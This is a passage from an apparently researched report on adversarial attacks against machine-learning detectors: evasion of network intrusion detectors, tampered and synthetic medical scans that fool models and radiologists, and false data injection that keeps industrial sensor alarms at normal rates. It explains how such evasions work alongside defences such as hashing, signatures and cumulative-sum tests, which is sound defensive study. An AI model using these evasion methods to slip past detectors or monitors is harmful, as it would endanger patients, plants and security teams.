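| Fully connected network | 100%, 0.5% | 50%, 0.1% | 90%, 0.4% | 86%, 0.3% |
| Convolutional network | 100%, 0.6% | 92%, 75% | 97%, 11% | 98%, 4% |
| Support vector machine | 100%, 0.4% | 0%, 70% | 100%, 0.4% | 100%, 0.4% |

Retraining restored most of the lost detection, and the other two attacks tested had similar results. Before retraining, the detectors failed in different ways. The fully connected network missed half of the malicious traffic with no obvious sign of failure. The convolutional network still caught most of it but also flagged three quarters of normal traffic, which a security team would quickly notice. These false alarms occurred because the researchers altered the whole test set, including the normal traffic. A real attacker would usually alter only malicious traffic, so the false alarm rate would not change.

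The experiment covers three days of one dataset and assumes an attacker who never updates anything. An attacker who could get fresh gradients each day would regain the advantage, although elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that an outsider could get them even once. They also acknowledge that retraining probably does nothing against changes made without the model's gradients. Attackers could also gradually poison a detector that learns from live traffic.

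*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that update after every record. With adversarial training, the five models lost 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points of accuracy under attack. But the attack kept only changes that caused a misclassification on their own and never combined several weak ones. The researchers also froze the models before the final attack and reused records the models had already learned from, so the results are weak evidence on whether continual updating protects a detector.

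### Fewer layers and fewer features

In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy published a second study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, on whether a neural network's design can make it harder to fool. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the same dataset, varying the number of hidden layers (one to five), the number of features (12 to 123) and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. They measured the share of adversarial examples that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

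Deeper networks were easier to fool on average, and networks with more features mostly were too. The most resistant design had one hidden layer and 30 features, and used ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. Under the strongest attacks, which could move a standardised feature by up to half a standard deviation, fewer than 30% of the adversarial examples fooled it. Despite adversarial training, more than half of the examples fooled networks with four or five layers and all the features when those networks used ReLU, and nearly all did when they used the two other activation functions.

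The small network lost little performance on unaltered traffic, where it caught 99.9% of attacks. Reducing the number of features to 12 lowered this rate to 95%. It also made the networks easier to fool than those with 30 features when the perturbations were smaller.

The comparison changes depth, number of features and training method at once, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage partly to gradient masking. Where a unit outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so an attack that follows gradients gets no direction from it. Such an attack can miss a damaging change that an attacker who doesn't use gradients might still find. The study tested only gradient attacks in feature space, with full access to the model. The researchers call this threat model intentionally generous and doubt that real attackers could use such methods.

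### A language model against decision trees

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, September 2026) compared two kinds of detector. One was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The other was RoBERTa, a small language model that Atif and Ali fine-tuned to classify network flows written out as text, with each feature's name beside its value. They drew 50,000 normal and 50,000 attack flows from each of two sets of simulated traffic, one from an Australian network and one from a Canadian network.

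When trained and tested on the same network, the two detectors performed almost equally well. For the evasion test, Atif and Ali then moved each attack flow in the Australian data towards the average normal flow. Six of the 29 features, such as the protocol, stayed fixed. At a strength of 0.2, each of the others moved a fifth of the way, so a flow with 1,000 packets would end up with 808 if normal flows averaged 40. Atif and Ali kept packet counts whole, ruled out negative values and left normal traffic unaltered.

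The detection rates below follow from their published scores.

| Strength of the change | XGBoost detection rate | RoBERTa detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 49.0% | 86.7% |

The false-alarm rate stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa throughout. On Axelsson's site, XGBoost would produce about 5,700 false alerts a day with or without the attack. An attack at a strength of 0.2 would reduce real alerts from 20 to 9, which would hardly change the total number of alerts.

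XGBoost's detection rate partly recovers at higher attack strengths. Atif and Ali suggest that a flow crosses the thresholds of different trees at different points, and that some of these crossings push its score back up, but they did not test this explanation. They trained RoBERTa only once, so a second run might give different figures. They acknowledge that some of the altered flows might not be possible in real traffic. On the other hand, their attack moved all flows towards a single average, and an attack that made each flow imitate a similar normal one might work better. XGBoost also processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa, which matters on a busy network.

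Changing networks harmed the detectors more than the evasion attack did. When trained on the Australian data and tested on the Canadian data, both detectors caught 87% of attacks, but XGBoost also flagged 27% of normal traffic and RoBERTa 78%. With the datasets swapped, XGBoost caught only 4% of attacks and RoBERTa 3%, so a detector trained on a different network can miss nearly all attacks even when no one tries to evade it.

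### Attacks without access or feedback

The sceptics' strongest point is that a detector sends its alerts to the security team and gives the attacker no feedback, whereas a fraudster learns whether a lender has approved an application. An attacker who could read the alerts would already have broken into the security system and would have simpler options than calculating gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy also cite a position paper in which researchers from industry and universities argue that real attackers don't compute gradients.

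Some evasions require no knowledge of the detector, access to it or feedback from it. In 2024, Apruzzese and colleagues tested this approach by adding small amounts of random padding to packets. The packets remained valid and the attack still worked. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this the most practical method in the literature. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024), they repeated the experiment with the original code and data and found that the changes sometimes reduced detection and sometimes had no measurable effect. They warn that padding can also make an attack easier to detect. Their defence, which leaves out features that attackers can easily change, largely prevented the drop in detection.

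Attackers can also evade detection by changing when they send packets. Many industrial detectors calculate features over fixed time windows, so the same packets can produce different values depending on which window they fall into. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) tests a method that changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets. The method works without querying the detector or modelling normal traffic, but it relies on a guess about the length of the windows. It reduced detection of attacks with enough packets and had almost no effect on others. A comparison attack that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often.

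An attacker without full access to the detector can also try to infer its behaviour from response times, but elShehaby and Matrawy point out that these vary with network load too. Another option is to train a substitute model on intercepted traffic. The main study of this method gave the attacker half of the detector's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic.

The evidence supports the sceptics on gradient attacks, which require access that outsiders rarely have. But it doesn't support the broader claim that evasion is impractical, because trying a blind change takes almost no effort. It is also less risky than it sounds, because if the padding makes the laptop's traffic more suspicious, the analyst receives one more alert in a list of about 1,020, most of which are false. Blind attacks are unreliable, however, because the attacker cannot know beforehand whether a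 change will help.

### Other records of the intrusion

An attacker can evade the detector by altering the traffic it measures, but still has to act on the company's computers. The log on an accountant's laptop, called an endpoint log, may show that an unfamiliar program started at 3 a.m. and read files the accountant never uses. The database may record a request for 50,000 customer records. Padding the packets or changing their timing doesn't change either entry. Malware that controls the laptop may be able to delete the laptop's log, so a copy on a separate machine is more trustworthy.

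Signature rules can also catch the intrusion. A rule that looks for connections to a known malicious server still matches if the malware changes only the size or timing of its packets. The rule fails if the server is new, and encryption can hide the content from rules that search for particular text. Axelsson notes that in 1988 researchers were already recommending a combination of signatures and anomaly detection.

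The effect of an evasion depends partly on how a company combines its checks. Suppose a check on the endpoint logs has a 70% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the network detector's. Suppose also that evasion lowers the network detector's detection rate from 99% to 45%, roughly XGBoost's worst result. With Axelsson's 20 attack events among a million, the daily figures would be as follows.

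| When the company raises an alert | False alerts | Real alerts without evasion | Real alerts with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network detector responds | 1,000 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Both checks respond | 1 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| Either check responds | 2,000 | 19.9 | 16.7 |

If the company requires both checks to respond, nearly every alert is real, but an attacker has to evade only one of them. If it accepts an alert from either check, it still catches most of the attack events during an evasion, but gets twice as many false alerts. The company could investigate alerts raised by both checks immediately and keep the rest for later searches. In practice, it would get more than one false joint alert a day, because a harmless event such as a software update can be unusual enough to trigger both checks.

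Sometimes analysts learn of a missed attack only from the damage it causes. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose detector misses a wave of disguised packets. Hours later, analysts investigate a rise in failed transactions, go back through the stored traffic and label the packets as malicious. In the paper's experiments, a detector improved its accuracy by 30% after two or three updates with only 25 to 30 samples each. The firm could not begin such updates until its analysts had traced the failed transactions to the packets.

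## Human readers and manipulated medical images

A radiologist can look at the same scan that a diagnostic model classifies, while hardly anyone looks at the packets that an intrusion detector scores. Hospitals therefore have a trained person who can judge the input without the model's help, which most security teams and lenders lack. How much this helps depends on what the attacker changed and whether the radiologist reads the scan independently.

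### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes how a scan travels through a typical hospital. A workstation next to the scanner sends the images to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The radiologist retrieves them and views them at the hospital, at home or sometimes on a phone. If the hospital uses a diagnostic model, the model also needs a copy, which it might get from the archive.

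| Where the attacker alters the scan | What the model receives | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner workstation or its connection to the archive | Altered scan | Altered scan |
| Archive, before anyone retrieves the scan | Altered scan | Altered scan |
| Copy on its way to the model | Altered scan | Original |
| Radiologist's workstation or viewing software | Original | Altered scan |

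With one hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues placed a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The hospital's network sent the image data unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

### What a radiologist could notice

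An attacker can alter a medical image too faintly for a person to see and still change the model's output. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, added calculated noise to a photograph of a benign mole. The picture looked the same, but the classifier went from more than 99% confidence that the mole was benign to 100% confidence that it was malignant. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed as little as one pixel and report that this can turn most medical images into adversarial examples. A radiologist has no reason to notice one odd pixel, but she can notice when the model reports cancer where she sees healthy tissue.

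An attacker can edit a real scan to insert or remove a tumour. The radiologist and the model then work from the same false evidence and may well reach the same wrong diagnosis. The radiologist might still spot traces of editing, such as a blurred edge or a patch whose grain differs from the surrounding tissue. An earlier scan could also help, particularly if it shows a large tumour that has since vanished without treatment.

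The attacker can also replace the scan with a wholly synthetic image, which may look convincing by itself. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) expect radiologists to catch many such replacements by comparing them with the patient's earlier images and clinical notes. An insurer that receives a single image from a claimant may have no such records to compare it with.

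### CT scans with tumours added or removed

Mirsky and colleagues ran the best-known test of edited scans. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. This competition pushes the first network to improve. One GAN filled a small gap in a lung scan with a cancerous nodule, and another filled it with healthy-looking tissue.

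Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience each diagnosed the same 80 scans, without knowing that the researchers had inserted cancer into 30 of them and removed it from another 30. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with inserted tumours and missed it in 81 of the 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans, so carelessness does not explain these errors. When asked afterwards, they reported nothing abnormal except some noise that one of them had noticed where a tumour had been removed.

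A cancer-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition did no better than the radiologists. It found cancer in all 30 scans with inserted tumours and missed it in at least 26 of the 30 scans from which tumours had been removed. Comparing its results with the radiologists' would have revealed almost nothing, because they were nearly always wrong about the same scans.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. Inserted tumours still misled the radiologists in 60% or 70% of cases, and removed tumours did in 87% or 90%, as the paper gives two sets of figures. The radiologists also mistook some genuine scans for altered ones and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues suspect that such unsure radiologists might not report their suspicions.

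Cruder editing was easy to spot. When the researchers automatically pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, caught all ten. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had a different grain from the surrounding tissue. But the radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake, and took about two hours to review the 20 scans.

### Mammograms with altered tissue

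Zhou and colleagues examined separately whether an edited image changes the model's diagnosis and whether a radiologist can detect the edit, two questions that the CT study had combined. They trained a model on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, then used GANs to add cancerous-looking tissue to negative images and remove it from positive ones.

The model had correctly classified 363 of the original test images. Altering these images reversed its diagnosis in 251 cases (69.1%). Removing cancer from an image reversed the diagnosis far more often (42 of 44 images) than inserting it (209 of 319).

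Five breast-imaging specialists then marked each of 436 images, half of them altered, as real, fake or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, and then judged a new set of images. In the table, a false alarm is a real image that a reader marked as fake or, in a few cases, unsure.

| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes identified | False alarms | Fakes identified after training | False alarms after training |
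|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Before training, Reader 5 identified more fakes than Reader 3 but flagged real images almost as often, so her answers did little to distinguish the two. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the more experienced readers with little downside. The gap between the rates at which readers flagged fake and real images supports a less favourable view, because it clearly widened only for Reader 3, from 35 to 48 percentage points. Reader 2 found more fakes after training mainly because she had become more suspicious of all images.

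These readers saw images at reduced resolution, without clinical notes, and only had to decide whether each image was genuine. Radiologists might spot fakes more often if they had the patient's earlier mammograms, but less often if they were concentrating on finding cancer and did not expect a fake.

### Synthetic radiographs in 2026

By 2026, an attacker could produce a plausible X-ray without training a specialised network. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the findings from 320 real radiology reports to two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The findings covered enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia. For each report, each generator produced one image from the text alone and another from the text plus a normal radiograph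 of someone of the same sex and similar age.

Four radiologists judged the resulting 1,280 synthetic images, mixed with the 320 real ones, without knowing the proportions. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They detected 34.0% of the fakes generated from a normal radiograph, compared with 56.1% of those generated from text alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the generator keeps the real anatomy and grain of the normal image and only has to add the disease.

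The researchers then showed each radiologist the fakes of this harder kind that he or she had missed, each next to a real radiograph with the same disease, and asked which of the two was synthetic. The table covers only images based on a normal radiograph. The rates for single images are calculated from the number of fakes each reader had missed.

| Reader | Years of experience | GPT, single image | GPT, missed images in pairs | Gemini, single image | Gemini, missed images in pairs |
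|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41% | 98% | 46% | 97% |
| 2 | 16 | 30% | 92% | 31% | 91% |
| 3 | 13 | 46% | 72% | 56% | 69% |
| 4 | 4 | 5% | 61% | 19% | 78% |
| All | | 30% | 79% | 38% | 84% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because a reader who guesses will be right half the time. If a reader recognises a share k of the fakes and guesses on the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/2. The overall score of 79% for GPT images therefore corresponds to recognising about 58% of them, and Reader 4's 61% to about 23%. The readers also knew that one image in each pair was fake. In a hospital, a reader would naturally compare a scan with the patient's own earlier one, which the study did not test.

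Four fifths of the images in this study were synthetic. If only one in 10,000 were synthetic in practice, a hospital that took 100,000 chest radiographs would have ten synthetic images among them. At the rates in the study, radiologists would flag four or five of those ten and about 7,600 real images, so nearly every alarm would be false, as with Axelsson's intrusion alerts.

Another study from 2026, led by Mickael Tordjman, tested whether radiologists notice fakes when nobody has warned them. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, some of them made with ChatGPT. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew about the fakes, they told real from synthetic with 75% accuracy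 on average. Tordjman says the fakes often look too perfect, with very smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, so they could diagnose a fake image correctly without realising it was fake.

Other specialists have had similar trouble. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic brain scans as synthetic, but also 16.7% of real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* tested 32 gastroenterologists, who recognised every image made with an older GAN method but only 22.7% of those made with a diffusion model, the technique behind many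 newer image generators. Four images of each kind are too few to compare the two techniques in general, but success against one generator may not carry over to the next.

Spotting fake images seems to be a different skill from diagnosing disease, and experience does not reliably help with it. Residents and senior doctors did about equally well on the polyps, and Tordjman's study found no correlation between accuracy and years of practice.

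### When the reader and the model disagree

A radiologist can expose a change too faint to see by diagnosing the scan herself. If the noise turns the model's result from "cancer" to "healthy" but she sees a tumour, her diagnosis will conflict with the model's. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues consider such attacks easier to catch than edited scans.

Models and radiologists also disagree about images that nobody has tampered with. Zhou's model misclassified 75 of its 438 original test images, so even a radiologist who made no mistakes would have disagreed with it on 17% of them. A better model would cause fewer disagreements, but a hospital would still have many ordinary ones for each one caused by an attack. Its staff would probably attribute a disagreement over an altered scan to model error and not investigate.

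To separate the two, the hospital needs evidence about the file itself. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the hospital store a hash, a short code calculated from the image data, when the image is captured. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, so investigators could tell whether the model had received the original. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner add a digital signature. The standard file format for medical images already allows this, though they had not seen an archive that used it. Either method would also expose an edited tumour if the attacker altered the scan after capture and could not replace the stored hash or forge the signature. Hospitals could also use software that looks for traces of tampering in the image itself.

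The comparison fails if the radiologist never reads the scan. A hospital might use its model to decide which scans a radiologist will see. If an attack makes a healthy scan look cancerous, a radiologist will see it and may notice the error, but if an attack makes a cancerous scan look healthy, no radiologist will see it. Wrongful approvals pose a similar problem for the lender, because nobody reviews the errors that the attacker wants.

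A hospital could have radiologists read a random 5% of the scans that the model clears. A single altered scan would have only a 5% chance of being read. With 20 altered scans, the chance that radiologists would read at least one is 64%, so sampling is much better at detecting an attack on many patients than an attack on one.

A radiologist who opens every scan may still show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice in place of one's own judgment. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 90% of the cancers that an attack has hidden from the model, but defers to the model's "healthy" result in 30% of those cases. She would then find only 63%. These numbers are invented. The experiments of Mirsky, Zhou and Wang do not provide measured ones, because their readers judged the images without a model's advice. A hospital could reduce the problem by having radiologists record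 their own findings before they see the model's.

Automation bias differs from inattentional blindness, in which someone absorbed in one task misses something else in plain view. Mirsky and colleagues suggest inattentional blindness as a reason radiologists searching for large nodules overlooked traces of editing. Hiding the model's result would not prevent such lapses.

### Who would alter a scan, and why

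Finlayson and colleagues looked for motives in American medical billing, where doctors already adjust what they submit to get paid. These adjustments require no knowledge of machine learning. Some doctors choose codes for more expensive services than they provided, and others leave out a true diagnosis because an insurer tends to reject it in combination with another.

Finlayson and colleagues expect methods of deceiving insurers to escalate as insurers add checks. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic could first send pictures of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer began verifying whose mole it was, the clinic could photograph the right mole and add imperceptible noise. They also imagine a drug company altering post-treatment images so that a regulator's model reports an improvement, and a doctor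 wording a patient's record so that an insurer's model approves a painkiller the patient needs.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) replies that adversarial examples can closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the recommendations in the paper he is answering may do more harm than good. The painkiller case supports him, because blocking the doctor's wording would also prevent the doctor from correcting the model if it had wrongly refused the patient.

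Mirsky and colleagues consider more dramatic motives, such as getting a politician to resign by inserting a tumour into their scan. They also describe an attacker who alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. A speaker quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* outlines a similar threat, in which the attacker would want the hospital to know about the tampering but not where it was.

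Most intruders who have broken into a hospital's systems seem to have simpler ways to do harm than editing a scan with AI. They could swap two patients' scans, change a written report, or lock the archive and demand a ransom. AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology* makes the related point that the weaknesses behind AI attacks on scans are much more basic than the AI itself. It cites an investigation that found the data of millions of patients exposed through carelessly secured archives. The advantage of editing the scan rather than the report is that a second radiologist who checks the images will find the same false tumour.

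The objection is weaker for people who don't need to break in. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier paper by Finlayson's group, points out that the person who supplies an input can manipulate the output without any access to the deployed model. The clinic that photographs the mole supplies the input, so it could do this.

Such a clinic could still send another patient's picture instead of calculating noise. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, accepts this. He also calls attacks on imaging models hypothetical, since he knew of no insurer or regulator that used such models to approve claims. But he thinks many doctors who would refuse to submit a false image would be comfortable rotating a genuine one or choosing the most favourable of several. Either way, a reviewer would see a real picture of the right patient.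 A hash taken at capture would expose a rotation made afterwards, but not a photograph chosen from several or one taken with the camera at an angle.

Wang and colleagues warn that patients could also use an image generator to add signs of disease to their own normal radiographs and submit them with insurance or disability claims. The insurer's medical reviewer would then have to spot the fake, probably without being told to look for one. Radiologists in Wang's study caught about a third of the fakes. Insurers would have a stronger check if they requested the scan directly from the hospital that took it, much as a lender can confirm an applicant's income with her employer.

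## Sensor alarms in industrial maintenance

Plant staff know the condition of a bearing inside a running machine mainly from sensors, because they cannot look at it directly, as a radiologist can look at a scan without the model's help. The alarms that might expose false readings usually depend on the same sensors as the model.

### From sensor readings to a repair date

*SurvCF(t)* (2026) distinguishes reactive maintenance, which repairs a machine after it breaks down, from preventive maintenance, which services it at fixed intervals, and predictive maintenance, which services it when its condition requires. Fixed intervals are wasteful. According to *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), they lead airlines to discard expensive engine parts that could have run longer. Predictive maintenance instead relies on an estimate of the machine's remaining useful life, the time it can run before it fails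 or needs repair.

To train a model that predicts how long a machine has left, a developer needs the histories of machines that ran until they failed. If an engine failed after 192 hours, its record at hour 150 gets the label 42, because it had 42 hours left. Developers often cap the label at a fixed value, since a nearly new machine shows so little wear that its readings look much the same with 200 hours left as with 300. The input is a window of recent readings, such as the last 80 hourly values from each of 21 sensors. The trained model uses the latest window from a running engine to estimate the hours left. When the estimate falls below a set limit, the system alerts staff to schedule maintenance.

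Another method measures how far the readings depart from those of a healthy machine. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes models that learn to reconstruct normal readings. The reconstruction error grows fairly steadily as a bearing or gear wears under a constant load. Suppose earlier bearings failed when the error reached 0.16, and the error is now 0.10 and rises by 0.01 a week. The model predicts that the bearing will last six more weeks. If an attacker alters the readings so that the error falls to 0.06, the prediction becomes ten weeks, and the plant may put off the repair until the bearing fails. If the attacker raises the error to 0.14 instead, the prediction drops to two weeks, and the plant replaces the bearing about a month early.

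A delayed repair eventually causes a breakdown, which staff may blame on an ordinary forecasting error. Staff may never learn that a repair was needless unless a mechanic inspects the old part and finds little wear.

Researchers call tampering with sensor data "false data injection". Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, list three places where an attacker can do this: the sensor itself, the link that carries its data, and the software that processes the data. They consider the sensor the hardest to attack, because the attacker needs physical access.

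### The residual and the chi-squared alarm

The usual check compares each reading with a prediction. A Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, predicts the next reading from earlier readings and the control settings, and then corrects its estimate of the machine's state when the actual reading arrives. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. For a single sensor with residual r and normal standard deviation σ, the alarm uses

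z = (r/σ)²

and goes off when z exceeds a limit α. With several sensors, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r lists all the residuals and Σ describes their normal variances and correlations. If the residuals are normally distributed, z follows a chi-squared distribution, so the operator can choose α to give any desired false-alarm rate. For one sensor and a rate of 1%, α is 6.63, which means that the alarm goes off when the reading is more than 2.58 standard deviations from the prediction in either direction.

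*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) still describes this alarm as widely used in research on false data. The alarm's main weakness is that it uses only the current reading. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) points out that this makes small increases in the residuals hard to detect.

### Attacks that keep the alarm rate normal

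Real plants have noise, so the alarm sometimes goes off when nothing is wrong. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can choose the false readings so that it keeps going off exactly as often:

P(z > α during the attack) = P(z > α in normal operation)

In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) call an attack hidden if it keeps alarms at their normal false-alarm rate. Other researchers often call such an attack stealthy. Murguia and Ruths contrast it with a zero-alarm attack, which never sets off the alarm and can be noticed for that reason. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of 300 readings in a row without an alarm is about 5%, so an operator who kept count would start to suspect a problem after that many.

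An attacker must know a lot about the system to match the normal alarm rate exactly. Murguia and Ruths assume that the attacker controls every sensor and has perfect knowledge of the plant's dynamics, the filter, the measurements and the alarm. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues make similar assumptions in *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021). Their attacker knows the actual and predicted readings at every step, the alarm limit, the false-alarm rate and the normal spread of the residuals. They suggest that an insider or earlier reconnaissance could supply this information. The researchers use these worst-case assumptions to find the most damage an attack could do.

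Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) note in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* that if the operator watches only the alarm rate, hidden attacks can push a plant arbitrarily far from its proper state unless it has other checks. The alarm shows that a reading has crossed the limit but not by how much, so the attacker can put enormous errors into the 1% of readings that are expected to set it off. Anyone who investigated one of these alarms would see the error at once, but operators who are used to false alarms may not look.

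### A bias of half a standard deviation

Suppose an attacker without this knowledge shifts every residual upwards by half a standard deviation. An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate now goes off for about 2% of readings. If readings are independent, the operator needs about 800 of them to detect this increase with a test that has a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the shift. A one-sided test of the average residual needs only 25 readings to perform as well. At one reading an hour, detecting the attack takes about 33 days by counting alarms and about a day by testing the average residual.

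An attacker who can see each true reading before replacing it could add the same bias and also cancel part of the noise. If this reduces the standard deviation of the residuals to 0.89 times its normal value, the alarm rate stays at 1%. The table shows roughly how many readings different tests would need in each case.

| What the operator tests | Constant bias | Same bias with less noise |
|---|---|---|
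| Share of readings that set off the alarm | 800 | Never detects it |
| Average squared residual | 230 | 8,000 |
| Share of residuals above zero | 40 | 32 |
| Average residual | 25 | 23 |

Counting alarms cannot reveal the attack in the last column, but checking the average residual makes it slightly easier to find than the cruder attack. So a claim that an attack is undetectable means little unless it specifies the statistic used for detection.

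In a plant with many sensors, testing averages either produces many false alarms or requires more readings per test. Mode and colleagues mention an aircraft engine with more than 5,000 sensors. If its operator tested each sensor once a day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests would produce about 250 false alarms a day. Lowering that chance to 0.001% would reduce this to about one every 20 days, but each test would need about 104 readings instead of 25.

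A small bias in the residual can hide a large error in the reading, because the filter treats the false readings as real changes in the machine and adjusts its predictions to match. To keep the residual half a standard deviation too high, the attacker has to move the readings further from the truth as the predictions adjust.

### What cumulative sums add

A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small deviations until their total triggers an alarm. At each reading, the operator divides the residual by its standard deviation, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. With an allowance of 0.25, normal readings tend to lower the total by 0.25 on average, while a bias of half a standard deviation raises it by 0.25. With the alarm set at a total of 8, the test gives a false alarm about once in 740 readings and takes about 29 readings on average to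 detect the bias.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse a version that adds up z, so that it covers several sensors at once and deviations in both directions:

S = max(0, previous S + z − b)

The alarm goes off when the total S exceeds a threshold, and S then resets to zero. The allowance b has to be larger than the average of z under normal conditions, which equals the number of sensors. Otherwise S would keep growing even without an attack.

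Tunga and colleagues compare this test with one that sums z over a fixed number of recent readings. They consider an attacker who keeps z at the highest constant level that sets off no alarm. With their settings for three sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacker can keep z at the following levels.

| Alarm | Highest constant z without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Single reading | 7.8 |
| Last 4 readings | 5.3 |
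| Last 50 readings | 3.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 3.0 |

The normal average of z is also 3, so the cumulative-sum test leaves such an attacker very little room by this measure. The difference in actual damage is smaller because z is a squared quantity. Murguia and Ruths show that the limit on how far such an attack can distort the filter's estimate is lower by a factor of √(α/b) with the cumulative sum than with the single-reading alarm. In their simulated chemical reactor, the factor was 1.28. They say the factor is at least two for a plant with two sensors and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1.

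Another advantage of the test is that an attacker cannot fully exploit it without knowing the current value of S, which the plant does not send over its network. To calculate S, the attacker would need every reading since the test began.

A bias smaller than the allowance can still go undetected for a long time. Some of these attacks can be detected because the residuals no longer alternate randomly between positive and negative. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that a cumulative-sum test misses but a running count of the residuals' signs can detect. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) also uses the order in which large and small residuals occur.

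No test of the residuals alone can detect an attack that leaves their distribution unchanged. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes a family of such attacks. The simplest reverses the sign of every residual, so that a temperature two degrees above the prediction appears as two degrees below it. The filter then corrects its estimate in the wrong direction, but z does not change. The total variation distance between normal and attacked residuals, which sets the general limit on tests, is zero. The operator needs other evidence, such as readings from a sensor that the attacker cannot alter.

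### Comparing one sensor with another

Suppose three sensors measure the temperature of the same bearing and read 80, 81 and 79 degrees. If an attacker lowers the second reading to 71, it conflicts with the other two. If the attacker lowers two readings by ten degrees, the unaltered sensor looks faulty, and a system that follows the majority would ignore it. If the attacker lowers all three by ten degrees, the readings agree as closely as they did before.

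The same holds for sensors that measure different but related quantities. Suppose a plant's readings equal Hx plus noise, where x is the plant's state and H is a known matrix. The operator estimates x from the readings and checks how well Hx fits them. An attack that adds Hc to the readings, for any vector c, shifts the estimated state by c and leaves the fit unchanged. With the three thermometers, H is a column of three ones and c is −10. *A Deep Learning based Detection Method for Combined Integrity-Availability Cyber Attacks* (2020) gives this condition for power grids, where the attacker would have to know the grid's exact layout and the electrical properties of its lines. It adds that an approximate match is enough if the mismatch stays below the alarm limit.

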